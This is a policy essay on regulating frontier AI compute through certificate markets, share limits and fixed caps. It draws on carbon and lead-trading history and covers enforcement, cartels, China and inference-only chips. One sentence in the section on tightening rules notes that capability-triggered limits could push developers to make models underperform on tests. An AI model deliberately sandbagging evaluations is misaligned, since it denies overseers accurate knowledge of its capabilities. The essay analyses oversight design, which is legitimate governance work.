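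Falling demand for leaded petrol made the limits much more effective. The EPA cut the permitted rate by 91 percent, so total lead could have risen only if refineries had sold more than eleven times as much leaded petrol, and they were selling less of it every year. Compute, however, is growing, and if it doubled every six months, it would grow elevenfold in about 21 months and cancel a 91 percent cut.

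Crediting output also drew new participants into the lead market. Hundreds of businesses, mainly large service stations, began adding alcohol to leaded petrol. A station that mixed 100 gallons of alcohol into 1,000 gallons of petrol containing 1.1 grams of lead per gallon could sell 110 grams of credits without removing any lead. By the start of 1985, 300 of these blenders were reporting trades, and the number doubled within a year. The EPA had expected reports from about 250 refineries.

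The blenders helped replace lead, since alcohol also improves engine performance. But their reports were full of errors, and companies could resell false credits several times before the EPA noticed. Newell and Rogers suggest that the agency could have avoided many of these problems by giving refineries fixed amounts of lead or by limiting who could trade.

A company could get around a percentage limit on capabilities research by running cheap inference it doesn't need. Under a 20 percent limit, every four units of pointless inference allow one more unit of research. If compute costs $2 a unit, the padding adds $8 to the cost of that extra unit, which a developer in a race might well pay. Idle chips would cost even less. In their example disclosure, Dean and Larsen put 7 percent of a company's compute in a separate category for spare chips, downtime and equipment not yet in use. The regulator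 should leave this category out of the total when it calculates the share, or a company could raise its research limit by buying chips and not turning them on.

### Better averages and worse totals

American fuel-economy standards set an average for the new cars each manufacturer sells, but they don't limit how many cars it sells or how far people drive them. In a 1983 theoretical model that Holland and colleagues cite, the economist John Kwoka found that a manufacturer might comply by selling more small cars, and that the additional cars could offset some or all of the fuel savings. His model assumes a monopoly, but Holland and colleagues find that competitive markets can respond the same way.

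Two real examples come from schools, where the regulated rate is the share of pupils who fail an exam. In South Africa, pass rates in the school-leaving exam rose after 1997 while the number of pupils who passed fell slightly. Researchers partly blamed schools' responses to political pressure to raise pass rates. In Florida, schools classified more low-performing pupils as disabled, which exempted them from a new test. A compute regulator should expect similar responses from developers, who can improve their share by doing less research or by moving it to another company or category.

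### China's growing carbon market

China gives companies in its national carbon market free allowances for each unit they produce, so a power station that generates more electricity receives more allowances. The number per unit depends on benchmarks for each industry, which the government lowers over time, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy at Columbia University.

Emissions covered by China's national carbon market rose about 16 percent, from 4.5 billion tonnes in 2021 to 5.2 billion in 2024, according to S&P Global (2025). Caixin's *China Unveils Key Upgrades for National Carbon Market* (2025) gives the same figures but dates the second to 2023. Some critics have called the market a "paper tiger", though emissions might have risen more without it, and part of the increase may come from changes in which plants it covers.

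The evidence is better for emissions per unit of output than for total emissions. In a 2025 study in *Energy Economics*, Qin, Ruan and colleagues used monitoring data from individual generating units and found that China's national market had significantly reduced their carbon intensity, partly because they burned lower-carbon fuel. The older regional pilot markets had a larger effect. Qian, Gong and colleagues found in *The Energy Journal* that the pilots reduced coal use mainly because plants generated less electricity and shifted production between units. The plants' energy efficiency hardly improved in the short run.

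A rate-based standard gives companies little reward for producing less. Suppose a steelworks makes 100 tonnes of steel and emits 2.2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne, against a benchmark of 2 tonnes. It emits 220 tonnes, receives 200 allowances and has to buy 20. If it cuts production to 90 tonnes, it emits 198 tonnes but receives only 180 allowances, so it still has to buy 18. With a fixed allocation of 200 allowances, it would have 2 to sell. Some Chinese steel and aluminium producers told S&P Global that they would prefer an absolute cap because they could cut production more cheaply than carbon intensity.

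A target for emissions per unit of product may do little to limit total emissions. *China to cut CO2 emissions per unit of GDP by 17%* (Mo and Wu, 2026) reports that the government wants emissions per unit of product in the covered industries to fall by about 3 percent between 2025 and 2030. Total emissions from those industries would still rise if production grew by more than about 0.6 percent a year.

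최 reports in *中 탄소배출권 거래량 10억t 돌파, 2027년 유화분야로 확대* that Chinese carbon allowances closed at 98.11 yuan a tonne on 20 October 2026, more than twice their price at launch. A high price in a market with a fixed cap suggests that companies want to emit more than the cap allows, but in a rate-based market it suggests only that they find the benchmark hard to meet.

China plans to replace the system with full cap-and-trade, which it wants in place by 2030. Under guidelines from August 2025, industries with fairly stable emissions will come under absolute caps from as early as 2027, and producing more will no longer automatically bring them more allowances (ICAP's *China issues landmark guidelines to transition to absolute cap and expand scope*). An environment ministry official told reporters that China had started with a rate-based market because its emissions had not yet peaked.

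China chose a rate-based limit while emissions were growing and is introducing fixed caps where growth has slowed. This order makes political sense, but a compute regulator that followed it would have no fixed cap during the years when it most needed one.

### A proof that assumes a price

Bornstein and Bedi offer a proof that companies use fewer operations under their scheme for AI inference. In their model, a company that performs x operations pays a for each one and loses 1/xᵏ because its AI is imperfect. The exponent k describes how quickly more computing improves the results. The company's best choice is x* = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)). With k = 1 and a = 0.01, it performs 10 operations.

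The company then receives a fixed number of allowances, F, and can buy or sell them at a price b per operation. Each operation now costs a + b, because the company must either buy an allowance or give up the chance to sell one. Its best choice becomes x* = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1)). If b is also 0.01, it performs 7.07 operations, a fall of 29 percent.

The algebra is right, but the number of allowances doesn't appear in the result. A company with F = 10 would perform 7.07 operations and sell the other 2.93 allowances. If every company were like this one, all of them would want to sell, so the price would fall to zero and each company would go back to 10 operations.

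In a market, the price b depends on how many allowances the regulator issues, whereas Bornstein and Bedi assume that it is positive. With identical companies and k = 1, the price that balances supply and demand is b = 1/F² − 0.01 if F is below 10, and zero otherwise.

| Allowances per company | Market price | Operations per company |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 0 | 10 |
| 8 | 0.0056 | 8 |
| 7.07 | 0.01 | 7.07 |
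| 5 | 0.03 | 5 |

The cap therefore determines how far use falls, and the price only reflects how strict the cap is.

The proof also treats F as fixed, but under the paper's allocation formula, A = O × B × C, a company receives more allowances if it performs more operations. If each operation earns enough allowances to cover a fraction f of an operation, the company effectively pays b(1 − f) per operation instead of b.

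| Allowances earned per operation (f) | Effective cost per operation | Operations at b = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed allocation) | 0.020 | 7.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.015 | 8.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.011 | 9.5 |
| 1 | 0.010 | 10 |
| 1.1 | 0.009 | 10.5 |

Use falls by only 5 percent at f = 0.9, and at f = 1.1 the scheme pays the company to compute more. In Bornstein and Bedi's formula, f exceeds 1 for any company whose chips use less power per operation than the benchmark, unless the regulator offsets this with the factor C. Without that offset, the scheme subsidises operations at the efficient companies it is meant to reward.

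Total use can rise even when allowances have a positive price. For example, two companies with equally efficient chips might each perform 10 operations without a scheme. The regulator sets C so that f is 0.88 for the first company and 1.1 for the second. Supply and demand for allowances balance at a price of about 0.0167. The first company now performs 9.13 operations and buys 1.1 allowances from the second, which has them to sell because it now performs 10.95. Together they perform 20.08 operations, slightly more than the original 20, even though both follow the rules and the market appears active.

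A delay between use and allocation would weaken the subsidy. Bornstein and Bedi mention that the EU bases some free allocation on average output over two years. If companies valued later allowances at 20 percent less than today's, f = 0.9 would have the same effect as f = 0.72, and the company in the table would perform 8.8 operations. Allocating allowances by past use that companies can no longer change would remove the subsidy. Bornstein and Bedi describe allocation by past use but choose benchmarks because, they write, it does less to encourage investment in energy-efficient technology and policy-makers don't favour it.

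### A share limit in a growing company

Even if companies don't pad their compute, a share limit allows more capabilities research as they buy more chips. In Dean and Larsen's illustration, capabilities research falls from 66 to 20 percent of a company's compute. For a company with 100 units, this is a cut from 66 units to 20. If its compute then grows 2.5-fold a year, it has 625 units after two years and may use 125 for capabilities research. That is far below the 412 units it would have used without the limit, but nearly twice the original 66.

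The limit thus achieves a net reduction of 70 percent for as long as it lasts, but the absolute reduction disappears after about sixteen months. The limit in effect delays the company, which always has as much capabilities compute as it would have had about sixteen months earlier without the limit. Faster growth shortens this delay. If compute grew fourfold a year, the same share would put the company about ten months behind.

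Estimates of growth vary widely, mostly because they measure different things. Bornstein and Bedi cite a projection that the electricity use of all data centres will grow by 15 percent a year for the rest of the decade, and an estimate that the energy used to train leading models has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2020. Both understate growth in computing, because newer chips do more work with the same energy. Heim and colleagues found that the compute behind notable models doubled every six months, or grew fourfold a year. A share limit depends on the total compute of a single company, which none of these figures measures.

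| Annual growth in the company's compute | Capabilities compute after two years at 20 percent | Without a limit, at 66 percent | Share that would keep it at 20 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.15-fold | 26 units | 87 units | 15 percent |
| 2.4-fold | 115 units | 380 units | 3.5 percent |
| 2.5-fold | 125 units | 412 units | 3.2 percent |
| 4-fold | 320 units | 1,056 units | 1.3 percent |

The last column creates a problem for auditors. To hold capabilities research at 20 units while compute grows 2.5-fold a year, the regulator would have to lower the share to 8 percent after one year and 3.2 percent after two. If Dean and Larsen's audit error of 6 percent applies to all of a company's compute, auditors could miss 37 units after two years, nearly twice what the company is allowed to use for capabilities research. Audits would have to become more accurate as the share falls for the limit to remain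 enforceable.

### When algorithms improve too

Developers also learn to do more with each operation. *Effective compute* accounts for this by multiplying the number of operations by the efficiency of the algorithms, relative to a starting year. If efficiency triples every year, 20 units of compute do the work of 60 after one year and 180 after two. To hold effective compute constant, a cap of 100 units would then have to fall by two-thirds each year, to 33, then 11, then less than 4.

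A constant share limit falls behind much faster. The company allowed 125 units after two years would have 1,125 units of effective capabilities compute, 17 times the 66 it started with. To hold effective compute at 20 units, the regulator would have to cut the share from 20 percent to 2.7 percent after one year and 0.36 percent after two.

The tripling is an assumption, and the required cuts are sensitive to it:

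| Annual improvement in algorithms | Annual cut needed in a fixed cap | Cap after three years, starting from 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 50 percent | 12.5 units |
| 3-fold | 67 percent | 3.7 units |
| 5-fold | 80 percent | 0.8 units |

A regulator can count chips, but it has to estimate algorithmic progress by comparing models of similar ability from different years, and the estimate depends on which abilities it compares. Company figures may not measure this progress. For example, Bornstein and Bedi report that Google has cut its emissions per prompt more than thirtyfold, but that figure covers inference rather than training and could partly reflect cleaner electricity.

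A limit on compute may itself speed up gains in efficiency. Bornstein and Bedi argue that American restrictions on chip exports pushed Chinese developers to find more efficient methods, and that DeepSeek matched leading models at a fraction of the cost as a result. They welcome this because they want to save energy. For a regulator that wants to slow AI development, it means efficiency could grow faster under a cap than past trends suggest.

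Lifland warns that if the limit covers only large training runs, developers can use their spare compute for experiments on better algorithms. Covering those experiments too, as Dean and Larsen propose, should slow the algorithmic progress that would otherwise weaken the limit. The regulator could then lower the limit more slowly, although researchers would still make some progress with small experiments and ideas from elsewhere.

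### Rules that tighten by themselves

A regulator that starts with a rate can commit to tightening it, most simply through a *falling share* with a schedule published in advance. If the share allowed for capabilities research halves each year, from 20 percent to 10 and then 5, a company that starts with 100 units of compute may use 20 of them for that research at first. After two years it may use 31 if its compute grows 2.5-fold a year, or 11 if it grows 1.5-fold a year. The schedule reduces the total only if the share falls faster than compute grows, so the regulator has to forecast growth just as it would to set a cap.

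If the number of certificates is fixed, a *rising surrender ratio* acts as a falling cap. With 20 certificates a year and a ratio that triples annually, companies may use 20 units, then 6.7, then 2.2. But if companies earn certificates in proportion to their compute, the same ratio only reduces a 20 percent share to 6.7 percent and then 2.2 percent, and the total still depends on how fast the companies grow.

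With an *automatic tightening rule*, the regulator commits to a formula instead of a schedule. Suppose it wants to hold capabilities research at 20 units of compute. Each quarter, it divides 20 by the previous quarter's total compute to set the share that companies may use for this research. Because the total is one quarter out of date, companies may use about 25 units instead of 20 if compute grows 2.5-fold a year. This excess doesn't build up over time, and if growth speeds up to fourfold a year, the amount rises only to 28 units. With annual updates, companies could use 50 units at the slower rate of growth and 80 at the faster one.

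The table compares these rules for an industry with 100 units of compute and an initial limit of 20 units on capabilities research.

| Rule | Permitted after two years if compute grows 2.5-fold a year | If it grows fourfold a year | Is it a fixed cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant share of 20 percent | 125 | 320 | No |
| Share that halves each year | 31 | 80 | No |
| Certificates earned by total compute, surrender ratio tripling each year | 14 | 36 | No |
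| Share recalculated each quarter to aim for 20 units | 25 | 28 | Nearly |
| 20 percent of compute in the first year | 20 | 20 | Yes |
| 20 certificates a year, surrender ratio tripling each year | 2.2 | 2.2 | Yes, and it falls |

Only fixed caps, or rules close to them, control the total. Other rules can still achieve large net reductions, and one that tightens quickly can be stricter than a generous cap. But the regulator can't guarantee a particular total under these rules, because companies decide how fast the denominator grows.

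A formula that nearly fixes the cap might be easier to adopt than an explicit cap. A legislature that would reject a cap of 20 units might accept a share that starts at 20 percent and adjusts every quarter. This advantage may not last, because once developers notice that buying chips no longer raises their limit, they will oppose the formula as strongly as they would have opposed the cap, and they will have had time to organise. The formula should use the total for the whole industry, because a single company could otherwise report less compute in one quarter to get a higher share in the next.

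None of these formulas responds to better algorithms unless the regulator adds an estimate of algorithmic progress. Lifland describes an alternative, *conditional pacing*, in which restrictions depend on risk assessments or on what AI systems can do. For instance, the regulator might halve the research share whenever a model passed a specified test. Such a rule would respond to progress from any source, but only after the progress had happened, and it would give developers a reason to make their models do badly on the test.

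The regulator could also combine a share with an absolute limit and apply whichever is lower. If the share were 20 percent, the absolute limit were 50 units, and compute grew from 100 to 250 units in the first year, the share would restrain the industry during that year. From then on, the absolute limit would be lower, and further growth in compute would no longer raise the amount of capabilities research. ASPI (2023), a think tank, proposed a similar transition for China's carbon market from 2026 to 2030, with an absolute cap that would start fairly loose and gradually tighten. It considered starting the transition more important than starting with a tight cap.

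## Enforcing the scheme with few traders and many jurisdictions

Firms in emissions markets have nearly always handed in enough allowances, but they usually had little to gain by cheating and had hundreds or thousands of possible trading partners. A compute regulator would face a handful of very rich developers competing with each other, and some of their rivals would be in countries it doesn't govern.

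### What makes a firm comply

A firm that is one certificate short can buy one at the market price, p, or stay short and risk being caught. Sigman (2012), in *Monitoring and Enforcement of Climate Policy*, sets out the standard model of this choice. The regulator catches a firm that stays short with probability d, and the firm must then pay a fine, f, and still hand in the missing certificate. The firm therefore complies if p < d(f + p).

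Suppose a certificate costs $50, the fine for each missing certificate is $100, and the chance of detection is one in four. If a firm that is caught must also buy the missing certificate, its expected penalty is 0.25 × ($100 + $50) = $37.50, which is less than the $50 cost of complying. To deter cheating, the fine has to exceed $150, or $200 if the firm doesn't have to make up the shortfall.

The same formula gives the lowest chance of detection that would have deterred cheating in past markets. Sigman works out the figures for the first EU phase, and the others follow from the fines and prices she lists.

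| Market | Fine per tonne or ton | Average price | Chance of detection needed | Chance needed at the peak price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 2005 to 2007 | €40 | €18 | 31 percent | 43 percent |
| EU, 2008 to 2012 | €100 | €17 | 15 percent | 22 percent |
| US sulphur dioxide, 2008 | $3,337 | $380 | 10 percent | 14 percent |

The Acid Rain Program, the American sulphur dioxide market, has a high, automatic fine. A power station that exceeds its allowances must pay "without demand" (EPA, 2019). The fine was originally $2,000 a ton and, adjusted for inflation, is $4,928 for 2024 (EPA, *Acid Rain Program*, 2023). The agency also deducts allowances to make up the shortfall (EPA, *40 CFR Part 77*, 2015). Failing to pay or to make up the excess is a separate violation (*42 USC 7651j*). Sigman reports only 21 of these penalties in the market's first ten years, and every facility held enough allowances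 in 2022 (EPA, *Program Compliance and Market Activity*).

In the early years of RECLAIM, the Los Angeles market, the compliance rate was only 85 to 95 percent. Sigman cites research that attributes this to penalties that were less automatic and lower relative to the price of allowances.

In *Policing carbon markets*, Calel, Dechezleprêtre and Venmans (2023) studied the 31 national regulators that enforce the EU's emissions trading scheme. They estimate that these regulators should have collected at least €13 billion in fines, but public records show only €2.1 billion. Most firms complied anyway, even in countries that reported no enforcement action. Differences in fines and in the chance of being fined explain only 12 percent of the variation in compliance.

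Sigman suggests that firms feared for their reputations or their future free allowances. Calel and colleagues found little support for the reputation explanation, because publishing offenders' names had no more effect on publicly listed companies, which should have more reputation to lose. They also warn that the regulators' relaxed approach may stop working as caps tighten. There are hints in the data that small plants, which had looser monitoring rules, began to misreport more when the EU raised its fine in 2008. Higher fines without better audits may lead firms to hide their violations more carefully.

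### Fining a developer in a race

If a developer can buy the certificates it needs, cheating saves it only their price, however valuable its model is. For example, if each certificate covers one chip-hour and costs 50 cents, a developer that is 100 million certificates short saves $50 million by cheating. If the regulator has a 50% chance of catching it, a fine of $1 per missing certificate is enough to deter cheating, provided that the developer must also make up the shortfall.

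But in a tight market nobody may be willing to sell 100 million certificates, and a per-run ceiling would forbid a very large run no matter how many certificates the developer held. In either case, the developer gains the full value of the model by cheating. If a three-month lead is worth $5 billion, the fine has to exceed $10 billion at the same chance of detection, or $100 per missing certificate, which is 200 times the market price. The American fine for sulphur dioxide in 2008 was about nine times the market price.

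Fines of this size are hard to collect. Sigman points out that a firm can't pay more than it has and that firms spend more on lawyers when fines are high. Making developers hand in the missing certificates a year later is a weak deterrent, because by then they have already trained their models. If the cap doubles each year, repayment also takes half as large a share of a developer's certificates as it would have the year before. The regulator could demand several certificates for each missing one, as EPA did in the NOx Budget Program, where it took three.

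A regulator could instead take away the advantage by ordering the developer to stop using the model. The US Commerce Department did something similar in June 2026, when it forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), the government cited a way to bypass the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July. An executive order signed a week before the suspension doesn't specify who may halt a deployment.

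A law on compute certificates should state who can issue such an order, on what evidence, and how the developer can appeal. The order would also have to cover the developer's own researchers, who could otherwise keep using the model to build its successor even after customers lost access.

Regulators can also raise the chance of detection by protecting whistleblowers. Sigman notes that whistleblowers, who are often employees, reveal a high share of serious environmental violations. The AI Futures Project thinks interviewing and protecting whistleblowers might be enough to verify how companies divide their compute if the penalties were harsh, though it would still prefer auditors inside the companies. A training run that needs 100,000 chips also needs many people, any of whom could report it.

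### When one trader can move the price

The EU carbon market covers more than 12,000 sites, yet a few large companies hold much of the supply of allowances. Calel and colleagues cite research finding that big power companies' holdings look consistent with deliberate price manipulation. Many small firms hardly trade, which increases the influence of the large ones. Frontier AI has only a few large developers, so a market in compute certificates could face the same problem.

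In 1984 the economist Robert Hahn analysed a permit market with one dominant firm and many small ones. A dominant firm with more permits than it needs sells too few, which keeps the price high. If it has fewer than it needs, it buys too few, which keeps the price low. It has a reason to manipulate the price unless it starts with exactly the number of permits it would use in a competitive market.

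Suppose there are 100 compute certificates. A large developer values its first unit of compute at $100 and each further unit at $1 less than the one before, and the small developers together value theirs the same way. In a competitive market, each side would use 50 units and a certificate would cost $50.

| Free certificates for the large developer | What it does | Price | Units it uses | Units the others use |
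|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Buys 20 instead of 30 | $40 | 40 | 60 |
| 50 | Doesn't trade | $50 | 50 | 50 |
| 80 | Sells 20 instead of 30 | $60 | 60 | 40 |

Total use is 100 units in every case, so market power doesn't push use above the cap. But it makes the cap less efficient, because compute no longer goes to those who value it most. To follow Hahn's advice, a regulator would have to know in advance how much compute the large developer would use in a competitive market, and neither past use nor a company's own forecast is a good guide to that.

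Market power also affects enforcement. Chavez and Stranlund (2003) extended the dominant-firm model to find the cheapest way to make everyone comply. In Sigman's formula, a higher certificate price makes cheating more attractive. If the large developer pushes the price from $50 to $60 and the chance of detection is one in four, the fine needed to deter everyone else rises from $150 to $180.

Economists have tested permit markets in laboratories, where volunteers trade for real money. In a review of this work, Cason explains that experiments can test market rules when theory gives little guidance. In the most relevant study, Robert Godby's *Market Power in Laboratory Emission Permit Markets* (2002), a dominant firm trading with several small ones repeatedly manipulated the market, as theory predicts. If the same firm also dominated the market for the final product, introducing permit trading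 could make the outcome less efficient. Leading AI developers would be in much the same position, since they would compete for both certificates and customers, although laboratory volunteers are not AI companies.

### Buying certificates to keep rivals out

Nearly all bidders in a compute market compete with each other, so a firm that hoards certificates mostly raises its competitors' costs. In a carbon market, a cement maker that hoards allowances mostly raises costs for power stations and steelworks, which don't compete with it.

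Suppose a rival needs 30 certificates to train a competing model. The leading developer would earn $10,000 if it had the market to itself, but each would earn $4,000 if the rival entered. The rival can therefore pay up to $133 for each certificate. The leader would lose $6,000 from the rival's entry, so it can pay up to $200 for each and outbid the rival, even if it has no use for the certificates.

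If the leader left the certificates unused, total compute would fall by 30 units, but one company would then control the frontier. That company would also be tempted to use the certificates for a single enormous training run.

| Rule | What it prevents | What a rich developer could still do |
|---|---|---|
| No company may hold more than 30 percent of certificates | One buyer taking most of the supply | Buy through hidden subsidiaries or allies |
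| Frequent open auctions | Rivals having to rely on a competitor to sell | Outbid everyone |
| Certificates expire after a few months | Saving up for a very large run | Let certificates expire unused to keep a rival out |

A holding limit is the most direct protection, but it needs a clear rule on common ownership, and it may stop an efficient developer from growing. Auctions help newcomers most when each bidder can buy only a limited share. To stop developers from letting certificates expire just to exclude a rival, the regulator could require that, a month before expiry, holders offer at auction any certificates they don't plan to use.

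### Is pacing a cartel?

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling on AI companies to slow the development of their most capable models. He suggested that companies in democratic countries might agree on common limits, including on training compute. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX supported him the same day.

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that this would protect the leading companies from competition. They could spend less on the race without fear of being overtaken, while newcomers would struggle to pay for compliance. The article compares the proposal to the National Recovery Administration, through which the US government let industries coordinate during the Great Depression. It also cites railway companies that lobbied for a requirement to publish rates, which would prevent any railway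 from secretly undercutting the others.

The railway example is a warning about compute disclosures. If developers published their research compute use every fortnight, each could see whether the others were keeping to an informal agreement to go slowly. A regulator could reduce this risk by receiving the details in confidence and publishing only industry totals, but this would make the figures harder for outsiders to check.

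Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) argues that no developer can slow down alone without losing customers, so an agreed pace solves a real problem for all of them. But such an agreement is also a cartel on production capacity, and it may protect profits even if the safety motive is sincere. The article cites the Phoebus cartel, founded in 1924, in which Osram, Philips and General Electric agreed to limit the life of a light bulb to 1,000 hours and described this as standardisation.

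US law treats agreements between competitors similarly. The law firm Holland & Knight explains that a pacing agreement could count as a restriction on output under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law. Courts would treat an agreement whose only purpose was to restrict output as illegal *per se*, without weighing its benefits against its harms. If the restriction were part of a legitimate collaboration, they would weigh the two under the *rule of reason*. Companies that jointly funded safety research but set their own timetables would face much less legal risk than companies that agreed to slow down together. Existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection, and Amodei himself wrote that some forms of coordination would need government mediation or antitrust waivers.

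A private certificate market would be especially risky because the developers would agree on a total, divide it among themselves and trade their shares, as members of a cartel with production quotas do.

In a public scheme, the government would set the total, and developers would make no agreement with each other. If the government auctioned the certificates, any qualified company could bid on the same terms, and the public would receive the money. Il Foglio accepts that open, non-discriminatory safety standards can even help competition, but opposes any agreed limit on the pace of innovation or on computing power. Free certificates based on past use would be much harder to defend. In Europe, power companies and others raised their prices to reflect the value of allowances they had received for free, and the public resented the resulting profits.

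Established developers would still benefit under an auction, because their existing models would stay competitive for longer and customers might pay more. Fist and colleagues therefore recommend that governments avoid a regulatory system that could be misused to concentrate power in a few companies. A compute regulator could at least exclude the leading developers from setting the cap.

### When training moves abroad

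*Leakage* occurs when an activity that the scheme limits moves to places or firms outside it. The evidence from carbon markets is mixed. The French manufacturers that Colmer and colleagues studied kept up their production, which suggests that little of it moved abroad. But an estimated 55 percent of Germany's 2020 cut in coal-power emissions leaked to other countries.

AI training is probably more like electricity than cement, because a developer can train a model in any country with enough chips and power, and its customers won't notice the difference. A cap on training inside one country would therefore be easy to avoid. A cap on all training by any company that operates in the country, wherever its data centres are, would be much harder to avoid, though it still wouldn't cover foreign developers that don't operate there.

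### Whether China would overtake

*AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that President Trump has opposed slowing down, citing China and saying that "whoever wins AI wins". David Sacks, his former AI adviser, put the American lead at only six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*.

But some of China's progress depends on America's. Chinese developers use *distillation*, training a model on the outputs of a more capable one. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes a small DeepSeek model whose score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent after it trained on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model. Anthropic says five Chinese firms collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. According to the article, Chinese developers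 can briefly advance faster than American ones but never overtake them.

Drawing on an analysis by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow so closely. The leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as their Chinese rivals, which should give them a lead of about 13 months, but distillation lets the Chinese close about half of that gap. If the Americans slowed down, the Chinese would have less to copy and would slow down too. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States would lose part of its lead under limits on compute, but probably not all of it.

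The 16-fold advantage gives a rough idea of how strict an American cap could be. Sixteen is four doublings, so if each doubling accounts for an equal part of the 13-month lead, halving American compute would shorten the lead by about three months. A cap that kept American compute constant would shorten it further each year. If Chinese compute doubled every six months, the 16-fold advantage would be gone in two years. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted completely.

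There are good reasons to doubt that followers will always slow down when the leader does. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models because he thinks imitators can catch up with the leader but are unlikely to overtake it. Anthropic says its latest countermeasures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. If the countermeasures keep working, the American lead should grow, giving the United States more room for a cap. But Chinese progress will also depend less on American progress, weakening the argument that a cap would slow China.

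The AI Futures Project argues that American companies can't yet stop a determined government from stealing their models, so racing ahead could give China the same capabilities soon afterwards. Slowing down while improving security might even leave the United States with a larger lead.

The estimates therefore support a temporary American cap better than a permanent one. But politicians may never consider the lead large enough. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large it would have to be, and none had a clear answer. She thinks the fear of losing to China is partly psychological, so a longer lead may not remove it. In Global Times' *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, the Chinese telecoms analyst Ma Jihua dismisses American calls for restraint as an attempt to make everyone else slow down.

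### Markets that cross borders

An international cap would reduce leakage, but the countries would have to enforce it equally well. Suppose two countries each receive 100 certificates and allow trade between them. If one country doesn't punish violations, its developers can sell all 100 certificates abroad and still use 100 units of compute. Developers in the other country can then legally use 200 units, which brings total use to 300 units under a cap of 200.

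The EU reduced some of these differences by replacing its national registries with a central one in 2012 and its national allocation plans with a single plan in 2013. The United States and China are unlikely to accept a common regulator. They could instead ban trade between their markets, or let buyers use foreign certificates only while the selling country passes inspections.

A country could also comply for years while preparing to cheat. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines a hypothetical agreement in which the United States and China pause frontier development in 2035 and resume in 2040. If each country keeps adding chips during the pause, a secret advance takes less and less time. Suppose a country needs 100 units of compute to gain a decisive lead and can hide 5 units a month. That takes 20 months, which gives inspectors a good chance of finding out. If its stock of chips quadruples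 and it hides the same share, it needs only 5 months. An agreement that limits training should therefore also limit the stock of chips, or else make inspections faster as the stock grows.

### Chips that can't train new models

If fines and inspections fail, governments could limit what the chips can do. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) explains that most plans for stopping dangerous AI work would restrict access to large numbers of advanced chips, monitor what the chips do or shut them off. A certificate scheme could use similar technology. For example, a chip might need a digital licence to keep training, which the regulator would renew only if the developer held enough certificates. This would make it hard to train without certificates, but a hacker or hostile government that gained control of the licensing system could shut down an entire industry.

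In an October 2026 working paper, more than two dozen researchers proposed a *hardwired pause*, which would go much further. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make *inference-only chips*, which run existing models but can't practically train new ones. Governments would register the older chips, check that nobody was using them for frontier training, and gradually retire them. In Mint, three of the researchers write that such a pause could last a decade or more.

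The plan depends on the narrow chip supply chain. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it relies on mirrors from one German firm, Zeiss. A few governments could therefore control the supply of new chips. Large training runs would also be hard to hide. William Fithian, one of the researchers, told Nautilus that training GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most advanced public model, probably took more than 100,000 chips for four to six months.

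Inference-only chips would also solve an accounting problem for certificates. If most chips couldn't train frontier models, the regulator would need to meter only the rest, and developers couldn't switch spare inference chips to training.

Chips with a model built in are less flexible. The start-up Taalas already sells a card with one small model built permanently into the chip, as AI Central's *Hardwired* describes. Taalas claims the card generates text 74 times as fast as Nvidia's H200, but the card can't run a different model. If governments approved only a few models for such chips, the companies that owned those models would have a monopoly. The researchers acknowledge this and say governments would have to regulate those companies. Their proposal would also allow some training-capable chips in internationally supervised research centres.

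Critics doubt that control over chips would last. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, points out that within a year of tighter American export controls, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips for Huawei phones. Fithian replies that China still needs foreign components and is far from building the whole supply chain itself. The researchers' plan also assumes that both the United States and China want to pause, and Fithian concedes that imposing a pause on an unwilling superpower would be much harder.

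Better algorithms may be a bigger threat to the plan. *Is a pause enforceable* suggests that any such policy may fail once a dangerous training run is small enough to hide. If efficiency tripled each year, a run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 3,700 after three years and about 400 after five. Algorithms should improve more slowly when researchers can't test their ideas on large models, but a ten-year pause would probably also have to restrict research on algorithms.
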